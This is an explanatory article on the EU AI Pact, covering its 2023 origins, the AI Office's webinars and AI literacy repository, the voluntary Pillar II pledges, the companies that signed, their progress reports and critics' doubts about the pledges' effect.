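# The EU AI Pact: its two pillars and how the AI Office runs it

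## How the Pact began: the wait for the AI Act and the November 2023 call for interest

The EU AI Pact is a voluntary scheme through which the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, helps organisations prepare for the AI Act before its rules bind them. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Pact's first part, Pillar I, is an open network in which organisations share knowledge about the law, largely through webinars. The second, Pillar II, is a set of legally non-binding pledges that companies sign and the Commission publishes. The AI Office, a part of the Commission's digital department, runs both. By December 2025 the Pact had 3,265 members and more than 230 pledgers, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). News reports from autumn 2026 often use "AI pact"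 for a separate White House accord.

Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market, announced the idea for the Pact in May 2023. The Commission invited organisations to express interest that November, before the EU's legislators had agreed on the text of the AI Act. The Commission started this early because of the Act's timetable.

### The gap between passing the law and applying it

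The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The member states settled their position in December 2022, the European Parliament voted on its own in June 2023, and the two sides struck a political deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Entry into force makes a regulation part of EU law, but a duty binds only from its date of application, and the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) spread those dates over three years:

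| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; almost nothing binds yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring; the article on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge staff need to use AI with awareness of its risks |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot); supervisory bodies; most penalties |
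| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices |

These are the original dates that companies had when the Pact took shape. Legislators amended them in 2026, and the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* now gives later dates for high-risk systems.

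The 2026 and 2027 stages required the most work. A high-risk AI system is one in a category subject to the Act's most detailed requirements. A tool that sorts CVs for employers is a standard example, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The software company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to decide whom to interview is the deployer. If the chain builds the tool and uses it under its own name, it is both.

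The provider has to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of the data behind it, write technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them. On the original timetable, none of these duties applied before August 2026, more than five years after the Commission had proposed the law. But a provider could hardly wait until then to start, because the documentation and data checks cover how a system was built. Recital 178, in the Act's preamble, encourages providers of high-risk systems to begin complying during the transitional period. With the Pact, the Commission tried to organise this early compliance.

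### Breton's proposal

Breton made the idea public on 24 May 2023, after meeting Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, in Brussels. He said they had agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable", and would work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact ahead of the legal deadline. Liboreiro (2023) wrote in *'We can't afford to wait'*, a report for Euronews, that the wait could last up to three years. Even that estimate assumed that lawmakers would finish quickly. VOA, the American public broadcaster, noted at the time that Parliament and the member states had not yet begun to negotiate with each other. Breton was pressing both to finish by the end of the year.

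OpenAI's ChatGPT was a big reason for the hurry. It had reached a mass market while the Act was still a draft, and legislators were amending the 2021 proposal to cover the models behind such products. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT after its authorities found data privacy concerns. The Act might not apply until 2026, so it could not address these issues in 2023.

It is less clear how far the Pact was ever a joint project with Google. Liboreiro wrote that the Commission and Google had both committed to drawing it up. MLex's *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), a regulatory news service's summary of Breton's official statement, reports that Breton asked Pichai for help. Google did not immediately reply when Euronews asked for comment, so the contemporary accounts of the meeting rest mainly on Breton's side of it. Breton was in any case looking well beyond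 Google. In a tweet the same day, which PYMNTS (2023) reproduced, he wrote of working with "all major European and non-European" AI actors.

Breton's idea that day resembled an interim rulebook. He told a parliamentary committee that the broad outlines of the Act could be put in place in advance, to give "some elements of protection", and he raised the possibility of labelling AI systems. Liboreiro judged that a voluntary scheme would inevitably have limited reach and effect. That view gained some support the same day. A voluntary pact needed the cooperation of companies such as OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the draft Act too strict and told Reuters that the company might pull out of Europe if it could not comply.

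Less than a month later, the plan had become more modest. In a statement of 18 June, Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, repeated that Europe could not sit back until 2026 and said that he had begun working with developers. But he now said the Pact would inform the main EU and non-EU actors about the principles of the law and the democratic process behind it. He also promised that the Pact would match the final text of the law. This limited what the Pact could contain for the time being, since companies could not commit to the details of articles that Parliament and the member states might still rewrite. Breton said he would travel to San Francisco that week to discuss the Pact with Altman and with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

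### What the call for interest said

The Commission opened its call at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly, which it hosted with the Spanish economy ministry. The assembly took place in Madrid on 16 and 17 November 2023, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which sent a speaker. *European Commission unveils AI Pact* (2023), a client alert from the policy consultancy Access Partnership, described the call as global because companies from outside the EU could join on the same terms as European ones.

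The European Commission's call, *AI Pact*, sought "the voluntary commitment of industry to anticipate the AI Act" and to start carrying out its requirements before the legal deadline. Companies would tell the public which processes and practices they were putting in place by making pledges, which the Commission defined as "declarations of engagement". In a pledge, a company would declare that it was working towards compliance and give details of the concrete actions it had under way or planned for particular requirements of the Act. The maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, might have declared that it already documented its training data and would add a procedure for human review within a year. The Commission expressly allowed companies to proceed gradually, starting from what they already did and setting out a timeframe for doing more.

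The Commission would then collect and publish the pledges. Publication was the only pressure on companies under the call. The call contained no procedure for checking whether a company had done what it declared, and no consequence if it had not.

Alongside the pledges, the Commission planned a "community of exchange of best practices" among key industry players, where companies that already had internal guidelines for trustworthy AI could share and test them. Practices that participants brought to the first meetings were to "inspire future pledges", and the community was meant to secure its members' commitment to early action once the Act was adopted.

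In return, the Commission offered to work with participants towards a common understanding of the Act's objectives and to help them build internal processes, prepare staff and assess their own AI systems. It also said participants could gain visibility and credibility for the safeguards they had put in place, more public trust in their technology and, for the front-runners, a first-mover advantage. The Commission did not promise lighter treatment in the call once the Act applied, so a CV-sorting tool from a company in the Pact would face the same requirements as one from a company outside it.

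A more tangible benefit of joining appeared two months later. The European Commission's *Communication on boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) set out plans to give AI start-ups access to the EU's public supercomputers, which the Commission estimated could save a company tens of millions of euros compared with commercial cloud services. Access was limited to start-ups developing "ethical and responsible" AI, and they could demonstrate that commitment, "for example, by subscribing to the AI Pact". Membership was not required, but for a small company training a large model, its help in gaining access could have been worth more than everything offered in the call.

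In the call, the Commission said it would bring interested parties together in the first half of 2024 to discuss the Pact's ambitions and gather preliminary ideas. Once the Act was formally adopted, the Commission would officially launch the Pact and invite "frontrunner" organisations to make their first pledges public.

There was nothing to sign in November 2023, because the pledges did not exist yet and the Act they would refer to had no final text. An organisation that answered the call expressed a wish to take part but made no commitment. Counts of "interested" companies from this period are therefore poor evidence of how many were preparing for the Act, though they do measure demand for information about it.

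### The response, and the change to two pillars

Interest in the Pact grew steadily. When the legislators reached their deal in December 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* that around 100 companies had expressed interest. Later accounts say the call drew 550. *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*, a Euronews report by Kroet from 1 August 2024, dates that figure to the November launch, but von der Leyen's count shows that most of those companies must have come forward after the December deal. By the day of Kroet's report, the total was about 700.

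The design of the Pact changed over the same months. Every description from the first winter presents a single scheme for industry, not yet divided into pillars. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, from December 2023, describes the Pact as convening AI developers who commit to implementing key obligations early. The communication on start-ups, from January 2024, mentions only a voluntary commitment by industry.

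The two-pillar form seems to date from an update that the Commission published on 6 May 2024, which the law firm Covington (2024) summarised for clients. Pillar I would gather and exchange knowledge within the Pact's network, with workshops on responsibilities under the Act and how to prepare for them. Pillar II would deal with company pledges. The new AI Office would oversee both. With the European elections a month away, the Commission also urged organisations to act early on parts of the Act that could curb misuse of AI before the vote.

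Most of the May version was already in the November call, but the Commission now addressed the pledges to providers and deployers as the Act defines them, which brought in businesses that merely use AI. Its December press release had mentioned only developers. The Commission also expected those making pledges to report regularly on their progress, which it had not asked for in the November call.

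Separating the network from the pledges also let organisations join the network without intending to pledge. It is uncertain how far the Commission intended this in May, since Covington's summary refers only to "organizations" in the network. The wider audience was explicit by 25 September 2024, when the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) mentioned engagement with civil society and academia as well as industry. On its current web page for the Pact, the European Commission opens Pillar I to all stakeholders, such as non-profit organisations, academics and civil servants, and aims Pillar II at companies that provide or deploy AI systems. The November 2023 scheme was addressed to companies throughout, so a university could not easily have taken part.

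The timetable in the call slipped. The Commission had planned workshops on a first draft of the pledges for June and July 2024. On 8 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* that the Commission had postponed everything to the autumn, with no fixed dates, while it dealt with more urgent matters. Three weeks later, a spokesperson told Kroet that the Commission planned to hold a workshop in September on a new draft with a broader range of commitments, followed by signature in the autumn.

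Large companies were supportive but cautious at this stage. IBM's head of EU policy, Jean-Marc Leclerc, called the Pact's aim "a good idea considering future compliance efforts". Matteo Quattrocchi of Cisco said his company supported the concept and was "looking into signing up", and that he was waiting for full information about the Pact, due in September. On 25 September, the Commission announced just over a hundred initial signatories, compared with the roughly 700 companies that had expressed interest by August.

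## Pillar I: the open network and its webinars

Most organisations in the Pact have not signed a pledge. By December 2025, roughly 3,000 were taking part only through Pillar I. For them, the Pact consists mainly of event notices, a series of webinars and a public collection of examples of how organisations teach people about AI.

### Who can join and what they exchange

Pillar I is open to any organisation. *Preparing for the AI Act*, a summary on the EU's open data portal (data.europa.eu), lists public administrations among the pillar's members. A city government that uses an AI tool to process permits can therefore join on the same terms as the company that sells the tool. In March 2025, the European Commission's *AI Pact Events* page linked to an online form for anyone who wanted to be notified of Pillar I seminars and activities.

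The Commission designed the network as an exchange. AI Office officials explain what the Act requires and how to prepare for it. Members tell the AI Office what they are doing and where they are struggling, and they can share internal policies that might help others. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may publish these practices online if the member agrees.

The audience's questions are the easiest contribution to trace. The AI Office compiled the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act partly from questions asked during the webinars, and did the same for a page on general-purpose AI models, which The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported on 1 June 2026.

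Members' accounts of their own work are harder to track because many are given aloud at events. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026) describes one such discussion, held in Brussels on 15 December 2025 among pledgers, officials and other stakeholders. Lam works for Jus Mundi, a legal technology company that has signed the pledges. Companies said that it had helped to build on their existing teams for cybersecurity and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that mapping their AI systems had taken people from several disciplines. They were worried about the timetable and wanted clearer guidance. Participants also cited research from the London School of Economics in which employees gained about eleven hours a week from AI tools with training and about five without it.

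Under Pillar II, the AI Office also holds workshops for pledgers only, where they compare how they are applying specific aspects of the Act. The webinars, in which officials explain rules such as those for high-risk systems, are open to everyone, including people whose organisations are outside the Pact. The AI Office streams them on YouTube and posts the slides, so joining Pillar I gives an organisation little access that it would otherwise lack.

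### The webinar series

The AI Office held its first webinar on preparing for the Act on 30 May 2024, two months before the Act entered into force. ANI's *European AI Office Hosts Webinar* (2024), a notice from Portugal's national innovation agency, listed developers of AI systems and general-purpose models, civil society organisations and researchers among the intended audience. The slides, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), set out two main talks, one on the risk and quality management systems that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI and the other on technical standards. According to ANI, the AI Office also planned to address whether existing standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, were sufficient for compliance.

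The AI Office began a numbered series of AI Pact webinars that November, and did not count the May session in it.

| Webinar | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28 November 2024 | Architecture of the Act: its objectives, levels of risk and governance |
| Second | 17 December 2024 | Architecture of the Act: duties from February 2025, general-purpose AI models, high-risk requirements and standards |
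| Third | 20 February 2025 | AI literacy |
| Fourth | 3 April 2025 | Prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system |
| Fifth | Spring 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan and Apply AI Strategy |
| Sixth | Between the fifth and the seventh | Unclear |
| Seventh | 27 November 2025 | Support for small firms and start-ups |

The first two webinars were a general introduction. Three officials from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit spoke at the first, and a Sorbonne law professor moderated, according to the European Commission's *Webinar exploring the Architecture of the AI Act* (2024). The officials were among those responsible for implementing the law. The second webinar covered the duties that would apply to organisations from 2 February 2025, nearly seven weeks before they took effect.

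The AI Office held its webinars on those duties after they had begun to apply. The literacy webinar came 18 days after the article on AI literacy took effect, and the webinar on prohibited practices came two months after the bans took effect. The second webinar was meant to explain guidelines on the bans that the Commission had published only that February. The European Commission's *Al patrulea webinar privind Pactul IA*, the Romanian version of the event page, lists the bans on the programme, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in education, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Officials also planned to go through the Commission's non-binding guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Many companies have to answer that question first, because a provider of ordinary software has no duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

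In the fifth webinar, the AI Office moved from compliance towards industrial policy. The European Commission's *Fifth AI Pact webinar on the AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) describes a session largely about computing infrastructure, access to data, skills and the use of AI in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. The Apply AI Strategy, a plan to speed up the use of AI in these sectors, was still being prepared, and speakers discussed a public consultation on it that was due to close on 4 June.

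The seventh webinar returned to the Act from the point of view of small companies. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Pact webinar*, it covered testing in real-world conditions and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. It also introduced two sources of help, the AI Act Service Desk and the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which are regional centres that help firms adopt digital technology.

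The Commission had planned a monthly series of thematic webinars from January 2025, and its events page still described this series in March. The AI Office held only five numbered webinars that year, none of them in January.

The AI Office also may not have held all the sessions it promised. In the European Commission's *Second Webinar on the architecture of the AI Act* (2024), it announced further sessions in 2025 on high-risk requirements, and before the fourth webinar it promised sessions on both those requirements and the Act's transparency duties. None of the four 2025 webinars whose subjects are known focused on either. Unless the sixth webinar did, only the May 2024 webinar and part of the December one covered the high-risk requirements, which would involve most of the compliance work for a company that makes a CV-sorting tool.

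It is unclear whether the series continued in 2026. In April 2026, the newest AI Pact post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, was still about the seventh webinar, though the AI Office may have held later events without posting about them there. The Pact's fifth webinar had introduced the Apply AI Strategy, and by April 2026 the Commission was running a separate series on it. The Commission's *Apply AI events* page lists sessions on healthcare and pharmaceuticals in December 2025 and on robotics and manufacturing in January 2026.

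### The AI literacy webinar of 20 February 2025

Article 4 of the Act, as it stood in 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They had to consider what these people already knew, the context in which they would use the systems, and the people they would use them on. At a supermarket chain with a CV-sorting tool, for example, recruiters would need to understand the tool well enough to question its rankings, and the chain would also have to consider the applicants. The article set no curriculum, test or minimum number of hours, so companies had little guidance on what counted as "sufficient".

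According to the European Commission's *Third AI Pact webinar on AI literacy* (2025), the webinar lasted two hours and had two parts. In the first, the AI Office went through Article 4 and the help it planned to offer. In the second, it talked with Pact members about particular practices they had developed and what they had learned. A question-and-answer session followed.

The webinar did not fully explain the penalties for breaching Article 4. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), a law-firm blog post, national market surveillance authorities could begin enforcing the article from 2 August 2026, but the Act set no specific fine for breaching it. The Commission pointed out at the webinar that member states could still create one. Article 99, which sets maximum penalties for other breaches, did not prevent this. A company operating in several countries could therefore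 face different penalties for the same lack of training, and in February 2025 it could not yet know what they would be.

The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* referred readers who wanted more on Article 4 to the session's recording and to the collection of practices that the AI Office had presented that day.

### The living repository

The AI Office calls this collection a "living repository" because it intended to keep adding to it. According to the Office's event page, it launched the repository during the webinar. The document was probably online a little earlier, since the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) is dated 4 February, and Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Provides Guidance on AI Literacy Requirement* (2025), a law-firm blog post on the webinar, calls the repository "recently published".

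The AI Office gathered the entries through a survey sent only to pledgers, not to the much larger group of members that had not signed. Each respondent described its AI systems and its training, then answered a common set of questions. Two of these closely followed the wording of Article 4: how the practice took account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and how it took account of the context in which they used the AI. Respondents also described the results, the remaining difficulties and any planned changes. The AI Office then selected practices for publication and sorted them by how fully the organisations had implemented them.

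The version of 16 April 2025, the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), has 28 entries: 14 fully implemented practices, 13 partly rolled out and one planned. Nineteen come from organisations with at least 250 employees, and about half from information and communications technology. Three of them show how much the practices vary:

- Generali, the Italian insurer, offers basic courses to all employees, intermediate ones to those who use AI systems and advanced ones to those who build or maintain them. Employees must pass through an assessment to reach the two higher levels. The examples come from insurance. Generali reported that about 40% of participants saw their role evolve after the training.
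- Booking.com described training for its legal and public affairs staff. It began with basic terms, moved on to the company's own AI, such as the models it uses against credit card fraud, and ended with regulation. The company offered it as videos and podcasts and counted how many people watched or listened.
- Asimov AI, an Italian company with at most 15 employees, sells AI tools for legislative work. It teaches its customers about AI during the introductory calls it holds with them anyway, including why the tools sometimes invent false information. The chief executive later phones customers to check whether their understanding has improved. The company said it could not afford to run separate sessions.

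For a small firm, Asimov's entry may be the most useful of the three, because it describes a method that needs almost no budget. The repository is weaker as evidence that the Pact changed what companies do, because some of the programmes began before it. Generali launched its programme in 2019. Criteo, a French advertising technology company, reported 17 training sessions since late 2016, more than four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The organisations also assessed their own results, often by attendance or satisfaction, which reveal little about whether staff use AI more carefully.

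The Commission states that copying a practice from the repository "does not automatically grant presumption of compliance" with Article 4. The AI Act does give this legal advantage in other cases. For example, a provider whose high-risk system conforms to an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission adds that publishing a practice implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. If the supermarket chain copied Generali's three levels of courses, it would still have to judge whether they suited its own recruiters, and an authority could disagree.

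The AI Office opened a new survey on 2 April 2025 to find a wider range of examples, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Artificial Intelligence Office opened survey on living repository*. By November, it had replaced the document with a searchable, multilingual website containing more than 40 practices from businesses and the public sector. The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* announced the website and a summary analysis. An early commenter could not find the summary and complained that there were far too many initiatives in "this narrow area alone".

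### Membership and audience figures

In its December 2025 review of the Pact's first year, the European Commission reported 3,265 members and seven interactive webinars with more than 36,000 views. That is about 5,100 views per webinar.

But one person can account for several views. Someone who watched all seven webinars would add at least seven, and someone who opened a recording twice could add two without finishing it. Viewers may not be members either, since anyone can watch on YouTube. The total also doesn't show whether viewers changed anything in their organisations afterwards.

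The membership figure has a similar weakness, because it counts an organisation that signed up for event notices and ignored them the same as one that sent in its internal policies. The Commission did not say how many members had attended a webinar or shared a practice.

The figure is more useful for tracking demand over time. An AI Office official put the network at more than 3,000 stakeholders in data.europa.eu's *Next steps to compliance* (2025), the slides for a webinar on 18 July 2025. If the Commission counted in the same way in December, the Pact gained fewer than 265 members in five months. It had grown much faster before July, from the roughly 700 companies that had expressed interest by August 2024.

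## Pillar II: the voluntary pledges, who signed and what they reported

By December 2025, about one in fourteen members of the Pact had signed its pledges. A company that signs chooses commitments from a fixed list written by the AI Office and agrees to report on them a year later.

### From the July draft to the final text

Despite the delay to its drafting workshops, the Commission published a draft of the pledges on 22 July 2024 and asked for comments by 21 August. According to Privacy World (2024), a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the AI Office would then prepare a consolidated draft before a workshop on 4 September. The Office hoped for the first signatures by October and received them on 25 September.

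Like the final text, the draft had core commitments for all participants and separate optional lists for organisations that develop AI systems and those that deploy them. The core commitments seem to have changed little. Privacy World describes a mapping of systems "developed or used" in high-risk areas, while the final text has "provided or deployed", which is closer to the Act's terms, but the blog may have paraphrased the draft. The optional lists may have changed more, since the September draft that Kroet mentioned was meant to be broader. The European Commission says on its Pact page that the final version reflects stakeholders' input, but doesn't say which pledges it added or softened.

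The final text omits at least one of the Commission's July plans for Pillar II. Privacy World lists "templates and monitoring schemes" among those plans, but the final text has no monitoring scheme. Instead, participants agree to report on the outcome twelve months after the publication of their commitments. In May, the Commission had expected regular reports.

The pledges also became more uniform. Under the November 2023 call, each company would have described its own actions and set its own timeframe. The Commission's page still describes the pledges this way, but the final text is a list of commitments without dates. Companies choose from the list and need only explain "in general terms" how they will work towards their choices. This makes the pledges easier for a small firm to sign, but gives outsiders much less to check a year later.

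### What a company signs

Every pledger accepts three core commitments, which the EU AI Office (2024) set out in the final text:

- Adopt an AI governance strategy, to encourage the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards future compliance with the Act.
- Map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk.
- Promote AI literacy among staff and others who deal with AI systems on its behalf.

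The mapping commitment is probably the most useful preparation for the Act, because a company cannot plan for the high-risk rules until it knows which of its systems they cover. The literacy commitment closely follows Article 4 of the Act, and the governance commitment is partly a promise to use more AI.

Pledgers can add any of seventeen optional commitments, either when they sign or later:

| Subject | Ten commitments for developers | Seven commitments for deployers |
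|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; adopt measures to reduce risks | Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of people affected |
| Data and logging | Adopt policies for high-quality training and testing data; build in logs that make the system's operation traceable | None |
| Human oversight | Ensure human oversight of high-risk systems | Ensure human oversight of high-risk systems |
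| Labelling | Mark AI-generated content so that it is detectable, for example with watermarks; give deployers the means to label deepfakes; give them the means to label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Label deepfakes; label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Informing people | Tell deployers how to use a system and what its limits are; design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; explain AI-assisted decisions that harm their health, safety or rights; inform workers and their representatives about AI in the workplace |

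The menu covers less than the Act does. For example, it has no commitment on technical documentation and none on the banned practices.

The wording weakens the commitments further. If the maker of a CV-sorting tool takes the logging commitment, it agrees to make "best efforts" to meet it or contribute to meeting it, "to the extent feasible" and where relevant in light of future obligations. It can apply the commitment to all its systems or only certain ones. A company can make its best efforts and still fail to build the logs without breaking its promise, and the feasibility clause limits how much it has to try. The text defines neither phrase, and each company judges for itself what they require.

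Some of this caution is reasonable. A company that buys a system cannot rewrite its supplier's software, and under the text, the option to "contribute" is for organisations whose place in the supply chain prevents them from meeting a commitment alone. Companies also signed before all the standards and guidance on compliance were available. But the same qualifiers apply to commitments fully within a company's control, such as telling its own workers that it uses AI.

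The pledges impose no legal obligations on participants, according to the Commission's page. Their text contains no penalty and no procedure for removing a company that does nothing. Each pledge lasts only until the corresponding provision of the Act applies.

A footnote to the pledges says that codes of practice will mostly deal with the requirements for general-purpose AI models, and that organisations should not include them in their commitments. OpenAI's signature therefore covers matters such as its staff training and internal governance, but not the Act's requirements for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024, later updated) says that the company took only the three core commitments. In July 2025, OpenAI announced separately that it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models.

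### How a supermarket chain would use the pledges

To sign, the supermarket chain with the CV-sorting tool would contact the AI Office by email and choose its commitments.

The three core commitments would require some work straight away. The chain would decide who is responsible for AI in the company and what approval a new tool needs. It would then check its software for high-risk uses, which include the CV tool but probably not a program that forecasts demand for milk. The chain's recruiters would need training on how the CV tool ranks people and where it tends to go wrong.

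Three of the seven commitments for deployers clearly fit. The chain could check whether the tool disadvantages some groups of applicants, give recruiters the authority and time to overrule it, and explain to rejected applicants what part the tool played in the decision. The chain could also tell its workers' representatives about the tool, particularly if employees use it to apply for internal jobs. The labelling commitments would not apply, because the tool ranks applicants and doesn't produce content for the public.

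The tool's supplier would choose its pledges from the developers' list. Beamery, which sells AI software for managing talent, was among the first signatories. A supplier like Beamery could commit to checking its training data and to explaining the tool's limits to customers. The chain would need the supplier to do both in order to do its own part well.

A year later, the chain would report to the AI Office. If it had trained its recruiters but never told applicants about the tool, it could say so, or say that explanations had not yet been feasible. The Pact gives applicants no right to complain about either answer.

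### Who signed

About 115 companies signed at the start, according to Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, written for the news service Agence Europe. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gave 116. That was roughly one in six of the companies that had expressed interest by August. The total reached around 200 by April 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI-pakten*, the Swedish version of its Pact page, and more than 230 by December.

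As of July 2026, the list on the English page has about 250 names. The number of separate businesses is slightly lower because the list includes two PwC companies and both Aleph Alpha and its research arm. It gives only names, not the optional commitments each company took, although signatories agree that the AI Office may publish those. The Commission says more than half of the signatories took at least some of the optional commitments.

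The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, a page of figures, describes the signatories as of late 2025:

| | Share of signatories |
|---|---|
| **Region** | |
| EU | 63% |
| United States | 23% |
| Elsewhere | 14% |
| **Role** | |
| Both provider and deployer | 63% |
| Deployer only | 18% |
| Provider only | 14% |
| Neither category | 5% |

Software, IT services, cloud and telecoms companies make up 69% of signatories. The Pact has mostly attracted companies that sell technology and already had commercial reasons to follow the AI Act closely. Fewer than one signatory in five is only a deployer, like the supermarket chain. Yet many of the people affected by high-risk AI will encounter it through an employer, a bank or a school, and these organisations are often only deployers.

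Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were among the first signatories. heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* described OpenAI's signature as surprising, given Sam Altman's earlier criticism of the Act. But the three core commitments required little of a company that would have to comply with the Act anyway.

Meta, Apple, Anthropic and Mistral did not sign in September 2024, and none of them was on the list in July 2026. Varghese reported for Reuters that a Meta spokesperson said the company welcomed harmonised EU rules but was concentrating on complying with the Act itself. Meta did not rule out joining later. Its position is coherent, since a company can prepare for a law without publicly promising to, but it is also easy to take, because the Pact offers no way to check whether the company is preparing. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) attributed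 the absences to scepticism about the EU's AI laws.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that the Commission urged all companies to sign, but that private companies were "entitled to make their own decisions". He expected more to join over time, and many did, though not the four best-known absentees.

These absences matter less because the footnote excludes the Act's requirements for general-purpose models from the pledges, and Mistral and Anthropic are known mainly for such models.

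### What the reports show

By 15 December 2025, 105 of the more than 230 pledgers had sent the AI Office a report. Reports are due twelve months after a company's commitments are made public, so companies that joined during 2025 still had time to submit theirs.

The 105 reports should be compared with the number of pledgers whose reports were due by then, which the Commission did not give. That number was probably between the roughly 115 companies that signed at the launch and the roughly 200 on the list in April 2025. If none of the reports came in early, between about half and nine-tenths of the companies that owed a report had sent one.

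In its December review, the European Commission found the most progress on AI literacy. Pledgers had run awareness campaigns, designed training for particular roles and written guidelines for everyday use of AI. Many had widened their plans or brought them forward, often after hearing what other companies were doing. Large organisations had shared expertise and tools with smaller ones. By then the Act's article on AI literacy had applied for ten months, so some of this training might have happened without the Pact.

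The companies also reported that people inside and outside their organisations knew too little about the Act, that standards and guidance were not arriving in time, and that it was hard to work out how the Act fitted with other EU laws. They worried about how regulators would treat future AI technologies. The Commission used their feedback on the cost of compliance in its proposal to simplify the Act.

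The review gives little evidence of what pledgers achieved. It does not report how many companies finished their mapping or how many high-risk systems they found. It states that "all signatories" had started internal processes to meet the core commitments, but 105 reports could not have established this for more than 230 companies. The Commission also gives inconsistent accounts of what the "more than half" that went beyond the core commitments did. In the review, their additional measures include human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content. On the page of figures, they include free training, help for start-ups and adapting data protection processes, most of which do not correspond to any optional commitment.

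The Commission published this summary but does not appear to have published the reports themselves, and the pledge text does not clearly require it to. Some companies have released their own reports, including the Australian software company Atlassian, which took on the three core commitments and two optional ones, to inform deployers and to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI.

Atlassian's *From Pledges to Practice* reports that the company had carried out more than 175 internal reviews of its AI products and uses. Staff must complete a review before they get access to the AI models they want to build on. Atlassian at first asked as many teams as possible to do one, whatever the risk, and later concentrated on the most important uses. When a review suggests that a project could count as high-risk, the company works with the team to change the project so that it does not.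 Atlassian also told customers not to use its AI products for high-impact decisions, and built in filters that block prohibited requests. Some users did not understand why the filters had stopped them and kept rewording the same request.

The report is concrete, and Atlassian admits to problems in it. But the company is reporting on itself, and much of the work rests on principles it published in 2023, before the pledges existed. In announcing the report, Atlassian (2025) said that the Pact had prompted it to look closely at its "ongoing AI governance programs". The pledges plausibly gave a well-prepared company a reason and a date to review work it was already doing.

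### Whether the pledges mean anything

Critics doubted the pledges from the start. heise online wrote that companies often join self-regulation schemes to avoid stricter rules and, above all, sanctions. In *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, a report for the Italian outlet Eunews, Morucci (2024) wrote that the absence of Meta, Apple and Mistral was a bad sign for the effectiveness of European standards.

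According to Morucci, the Commission answered that participation is voluntary and helps companies plan work they will have to do anyway. This is a good reply to heise online's point. The AI Act was already law when the first companies signed, so signing could not get them an exemption. The pledges were never meant to replace regulation, and weak promises do less harm when binding rules are due to follow.

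The same defence makes the Pact's effect hard to measure, though. If companies have to do the work anyway, reporting that it is done does not show that the pledge made them start earlier. Snap, for instance, told Kroet that it was joining because its "values and ongoing efforts" already matched the Act's objective (*OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*).

The mapping commitment is also weak because it relies on companies to assess their own systems, and no regulator oversees the assessment. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Silicon Republic that under the Act, too, "companies get to decide whether their systems are high risk or not". He concluded that strong enforcement by regulators would be essential.

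In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, comparable to the Pact's pledges. These commitments are separate from the White House's 2026 accord. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

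The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, since most did not require it to publish anything, and secrecy about security can be sensible. Some high scores also mean little. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce them.

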